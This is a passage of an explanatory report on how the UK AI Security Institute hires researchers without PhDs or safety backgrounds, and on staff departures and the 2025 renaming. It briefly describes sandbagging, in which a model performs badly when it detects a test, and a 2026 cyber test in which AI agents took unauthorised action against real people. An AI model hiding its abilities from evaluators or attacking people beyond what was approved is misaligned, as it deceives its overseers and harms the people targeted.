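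Anthropic's own fellowship leads more directly to a job. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows later joined the company full-time to work on safety. Anthropic says it cares much more about the ability to do research than about credentials. Applicants need no PhD, machine learning experience or published papers, and fellows are exempt from the minimum of a bachelor's degree or equivalent that applies to permanent staff. The fellowship lasts four months, so the company can see how someone does research before deciding whether to hire them.

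### New stamps for old

Employers that stop asking for a doctorate still have to shorten a long list of applicants, and many use another selective credential to do it, such as a fellowship that makes offers to fewer than 6% of its applicants. AISI's Model Transparency team treats a place on MATS as a useful signal, and the team's head, Joseph Bloom, is a MATS alumnus. Google DeepMind's demand for frontier experience is similarly selective, because only a few employers can provide it.

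OpenAI has looked for even earlier achievements, in contests that people often enter at school. Its *Research Scientist / Research Engineer — Early Career Cohort* (2026), advertised in March at a salary of $295,000, is mainly for undergraduates and recent graduates who have done well in elite competitions. In another copy of the advert, OpenAI says many of its strongest researchers first stood out in mathematics or programming contests. AISI's Control Red Team also lists olympiad-level results as desirable.

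These credentials take less time than a doctorate, and a fellowship pays a stipend, but they are not open to everyone. A fellow usually has to give up other work for several months, and contests favour people whose schools or universities enter students.

Some evidence suggests that the newer filters don't reliably identify better researchers. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared information from applications, including education and coding-test scores, with mentors' later ratings of between 55 and 67 fellows in each of three cohorts. Together, these features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three, and the coding test had a small or negative association with the ratings.

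This result is a reason for AISI not to rely heavily on a coding test when it hires scientists. It doesn't prove that the tests are useless, since the samples are small and mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted.

MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* identifies an applicant's publication record as the strongest single predictor of publishing after the fellowship in the two cohorts where it was scored. This gives some support to the Misuse Red Team's interest in published papers. It is weaker evidence about people whose main job is to build tests or find weaknesses, since their best work may never become a paper.

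### What is unusual about AISI

Much of AISI's approach is standard among employers of AI researchers. AI companies also accept experience in place of a doctorate, hire engineers from outside safety, and vary their requirements by team. OpenAI's agent safety advert is at least as open to newcomers as anything AISI published in 2026 for safety researchers.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually require at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent, while AISI doesn't mention a degree in most of its machine learning adverts. This makes little difference to a self-taught programmer with years of good work, which all three employers could accept. It matters more to someone who might not apply because they can't tell whether their experience is "equivalent".

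Civil service rules also require AISI to apply its published criteria in open competitions, whereas Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification. AISI's vetting can require years of UK residence, while Anthropic sponsors visas for many jobs and mentions no security clearance in its London advert. The Turing's infrastructure post also required eligibility for Security Check clearance. A capable researcher from abroad with no degree may find AISI's residence rules a bigger obstacle than the missing degree.

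## Does hiring people without a safety background weaken the focus on safety?

AI companies also hire people who are new to AI safety, but the practice could matter more at AISI, whose whole job is to study the risks of AI. Nobody seems to have published a criticism of AISI for hiring this way. The relevant arguments are about AI safety research in general, so applying them to AISI takes some guesswork.

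Whether recruits have a PhD has little to do with this question. A virologist can finish a PhD without reading anything about AI safety, and many people with only a bachelor's degree have done safety research on a fellowship. If AISI drops the PhD requirement from a job advert, its recruits may have less research training, but there is no obvious reason they would know or care less about safety.

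The lack of a safety background is a more serious concern. Newcomers may choose problems that are easy to measure over ones that matter more, or overlook flaws that specialists already know about. They may also use what they learn at AISI to get a job making AI more capable.

### Choosing the right problems

The UK AISI Alignment Team described the first of these dangers in its May 2025 research agenda, though it didn't blame newcomers. Which alignment research is most useful depends on what other people are working on, so it is hard to tell which problem to work on next. The team says researchers therefore concentrate on problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others.

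The team was describing its own field, so people with a safety background evidently have the habit too. Newcomers may be more prone to it because they know fewer alternatives. A security engineer new to AI safety will naturally count how many simulated networks an AI agent can break into, but may not think to ask whether the agent would resist human control, which is much harder to measure.

To keep the focus on safety, the Alignment Team has specialists divide up the work. They sketch the argument that a future system would be safe and mark the steps that lack evidence. Many of these gaps are problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science, and the team says people can work on most of them without understanding the whole argument. The team thinks enough problems are already known for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment. A newcomer's lack of background matters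 much less when a specialist has chosen the question, so the risk of weakening the focus on safety is greater with research scientists, who choose questions, than with research engineers.

AISI has tried this approach on a large scale with the Alignment Project, a research fund it launched in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the fund's research questions by academic discipline so that researchers can find those in their own field. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund's advisory board includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Marcelo Mattar, who teaches psychology and neural science.

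UK AISI offered these outsiders support. In its guidance, it said that shortlisted applicants would spend four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, and that successful applicants could discuss their work with an alignment expert throughout the project.

The fund is a good example of AISI seeking people from other disciplines, but grant holders are not staff. It is also too early to judge the results, because AISI announced the first awards only in February 2026. AISI had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026 but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

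### Spotting known flaws

Some mistakes in safety testing are easy to make and hard to notice. In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute describes "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do, for example by performing badly when it detects a test. A model might also misbehave so rarely that a short test misses it. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, and an engineer runs the test 100 times. The engineer would have about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of seeing nothing wrong. If people then used the model a million times, it would do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times.

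Theoretical work has similar pitfalls. Debate, a proposed method for training honest AI, has AI systems argue in front of a judge, in the hope that telling the truth is the best way to win. Researchers have found that a dishonest system could quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute it. A newcomer who didn't know this could spend months on a method with a known flaw.

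People can learn about AI safety problems after they are hired. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* says lack of context is the biggest barrier for capable people entering the field, and recommends a free 30-hour course. BlueDot runs that course, so it has an interest in saying so. Thirty hours is probably enough to learn what sandbagging is, but not to judge a new argument that a system is safe.

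Safety specialists have gaps in their knowledge too. An alignment researcher may need a virologist to judge whether a chatbot's laboratory instructions would work. AISI's Autonomous Systems team borrows methods for analysing accidents from aviation and nuclear power, and its Control team wants help from security experts who know how to defend against human attackers.

AISI's own testing has shown why people who run hacking tests need to know how models can misbehave, and why alignment researchers need colleagues who can build secure test systems. *Updates on AISI's work* includes a 2026 report of a routine cyber test in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an attack that nobody had approved. The summaries of the test and the investigation don't connect the incident with any employee's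 background.

### Leaving for other jobs

AISI doesn't seem to publish figures on where its staff go next. The worry about losing them to capabilities work is most plausible for those who get the best possible performance out of AI agents, because a company could use the same skills to improve its products. AISI does this work so that its tests don't underestimate a model. In its 2025 agenda, it reported that its agent had the best result on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and came third among general agents on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

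Some of AISI's job adverts ask for motivation as well as ability, which should reduce this risk. Irving, the former chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he had never worked anywhere "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". He was also encouraging people to apply, so he is not a neutral source, but he could compare AISI with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where he had worked before.

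But commitment to safety doesn't guarantee that people will stay. Irving left for family reasons and co-founded a non-profit in California with two members of AISI's Alignment Team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. They launched it in June 2026 as Sequent and later renamed it Resolution. More AISI researchers planned to join them.

Resolution can also afford to recruit, and says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that its pay is well above what non-profits and universities normally offer. AISI has lost these researchers, though they are still working on alignment. A safety background may make someone less likely to leave for a product team, but more likely to get an offer from another safety organisation.

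### Who can train the newcomers?

Newcomers need to learn from experienced colleagues, who are scarce. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. The interviewees came from companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and government bodies, and most of the interviews were about technical work. The piece was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in AI safety use. Teichman describes it as a summary of impressions, not a statistical study.

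The interviewees' main problem was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations become extremely selective and prefer recruits who can already work independently. Some large organisations instead had room to grow, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them.

Losing senior researchers is especially harmful for an employer that hires newcomers, because fewer people are left to train them. If each experienced researcher can train three people, a team with four of them can train 12 newcomers, but only nine after one leaves, however good the applicants are. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, so it probably has more potential mentors than a small non-profit. Irving also said he would remain an adviser.

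Resolution may make the shortage worse. It acknowledges that it could compete with other organisations for the same experienced researchers, and it doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring. If other employers do the same, training people will cost AISI more, but its willingness to train them will also be more valuable to the field.

But some people who are new to safety have years of engineering experience. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI tools have written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. A software engineer with 15 years' experience might need a few months of guidance on safety but very little on engineering.

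Plenty of junior candidates have some safety training. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete safety fellowships in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. AISI could fill many junior posts from this group, so the case for hiring people without a safety background is stronger for senior engineers and specialists in subjects such as biology than for juniors.

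### Hiring people the recruiter already knows

When supervision is scarce, employers also want to be sure about the people they choose. Teichman found that employers trusted a reference from a respected colleague who had worked with the candidate more than credentials, interviews or even publications. This is reasonable, because the colleague has seen months of the candidate's work, but it favours people who already have contacts in AI safety.

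A second set of interviews, published in 2026 as *New talent is coming to AI safety*, covered 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people who led organisations or worked in recruitment. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, government and technology. Five people on the hiring side said that questions meant to test candidates' values instead tested their familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. Three organisations said they had trouble judging credentials from other fields.

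Most of the professionals had come forward after reading an earlier article by the same team, so people with bad experiences may be overrepresented. Many wanted operational or management jobs, and AISI may treat research applicants differently. But the employers confirmed part of the complaint, and one had also found that candidates with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

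In a comment on the article, a reader with experience of financial and professional services argued that recruiters without specialist training are unsure what a good candidate looks like, so they become cautious and favour people they already know. Another reader, who had spent more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, had heard several people in AI safety say that former government employees were too rigid for the field. That would be an odd reason for AISI to reject someone, since AISI is part of the government.

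Open competition gives AISI's applicants some protection against hiring that favours insiders. Temporary appointments exempt from open competition offer less protection, and published criteria that give credit for a fellowship can also favour insiders.

Hiring only from the safety community could also narrow the range of opinion at AISI. Irving thinks safety teams at AI companies pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of "a dose of groupthink". OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes a milder version of this argument in support of a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project. Neither was discussing AISI, and people from different professions can still share the same assumptions. But a team whose members all trained on the same few programmes is less likely to include someone who doubts what those programmes teach.

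### The change of name in 2025

Even if AISI's focus on safety has weakened, its recruits may not be the cause. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

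In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change" and argued that its new name was closer to what most people would expect such an institute to do. He also said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how it could happen. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, and repeated that risks could come from AI models themselves as well as from criminals.

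The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about AISI's new partnership with defence scientists. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (Khlaaf, 2025) did not mention hiring. In it, Heidy Khlaaf, the group's chief AI scientist, welcomed signs that AISI might examine the dangers of military AI, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could clear unsafe systems for use and that evaluators needed to be independent of industry.

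Hogarth, AISI's chair, said in the government's announcement, "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security." The 2023 plan's reference to national security knowledge gives this some support, but the remit did narrow. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism of the change from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

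Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* went further in November 2025, describing AISI and its American counterpart as focusing only on security risks. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's work after the change. In March 2025 AISI was hiring for its Control and Alignment teams, to reduce the risk of developers losing control of highly intelligent systems. Its May 2025 research agenda included alignment, the effects of AI on jobs, and emotional dependence on chatbots. Kyle himself backed the Alignment Project that July, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported.

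### Has alignment work shrunk?

AISI's blog gives a rough idea of what it has worked on since. Of the 41 posts it published between February and late October 2026, about ten were on AI systems acting against people's wishes or escaping their control, or on ways to prevent this. These included tests of whether models would sabotage safety research and a report on whether AI will become harder to oversee. In the same months of 2025, about five of 23 posts were on these topics, so their number roughly doubled while their share stayed nearly the same.

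Work on hacking grew much faster. Eight of the 2026 posts were mainly about how well AI can attack or defend computer systems, up from none in 2025. By this count, cyber work has not pushed out work on loss of control, but blog posts are a crude measure because one may describe a year's research and another may announce a partnership.

The mix of work within alignment may have changed more. Most of the ten posts describe tests of existing models or of the systems that monitor them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) still has an Alignment group in its Red Team, which looks for models that deceive people or pursue their own goals. The separate Alignment Team, which lost people to Resolution, did more theoretical work on how to make future systems honest. AISI's theoretical research has therefore probably shrunk, but the immediate reason was that specialists left.

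Even a clear fall in alignment work would not prove that hiring people without a safety background had caused it. Ministers can change the institute's priorities, as they did when they created the criminal misuse team, and AISI then needs to recruit people who understand crime. AISI would end up with more staff without a safety background and a smaller share of alignment research, but the ministers' decision would have caused both. A sudden improvement in AI's hacking ability could have the same effect.

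To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare AISI teams with similar tasks and budgets but different proportions of people new to AI safety, and track which projects they chose over several years. AISI doesn't appear to publish the staff records this would require.
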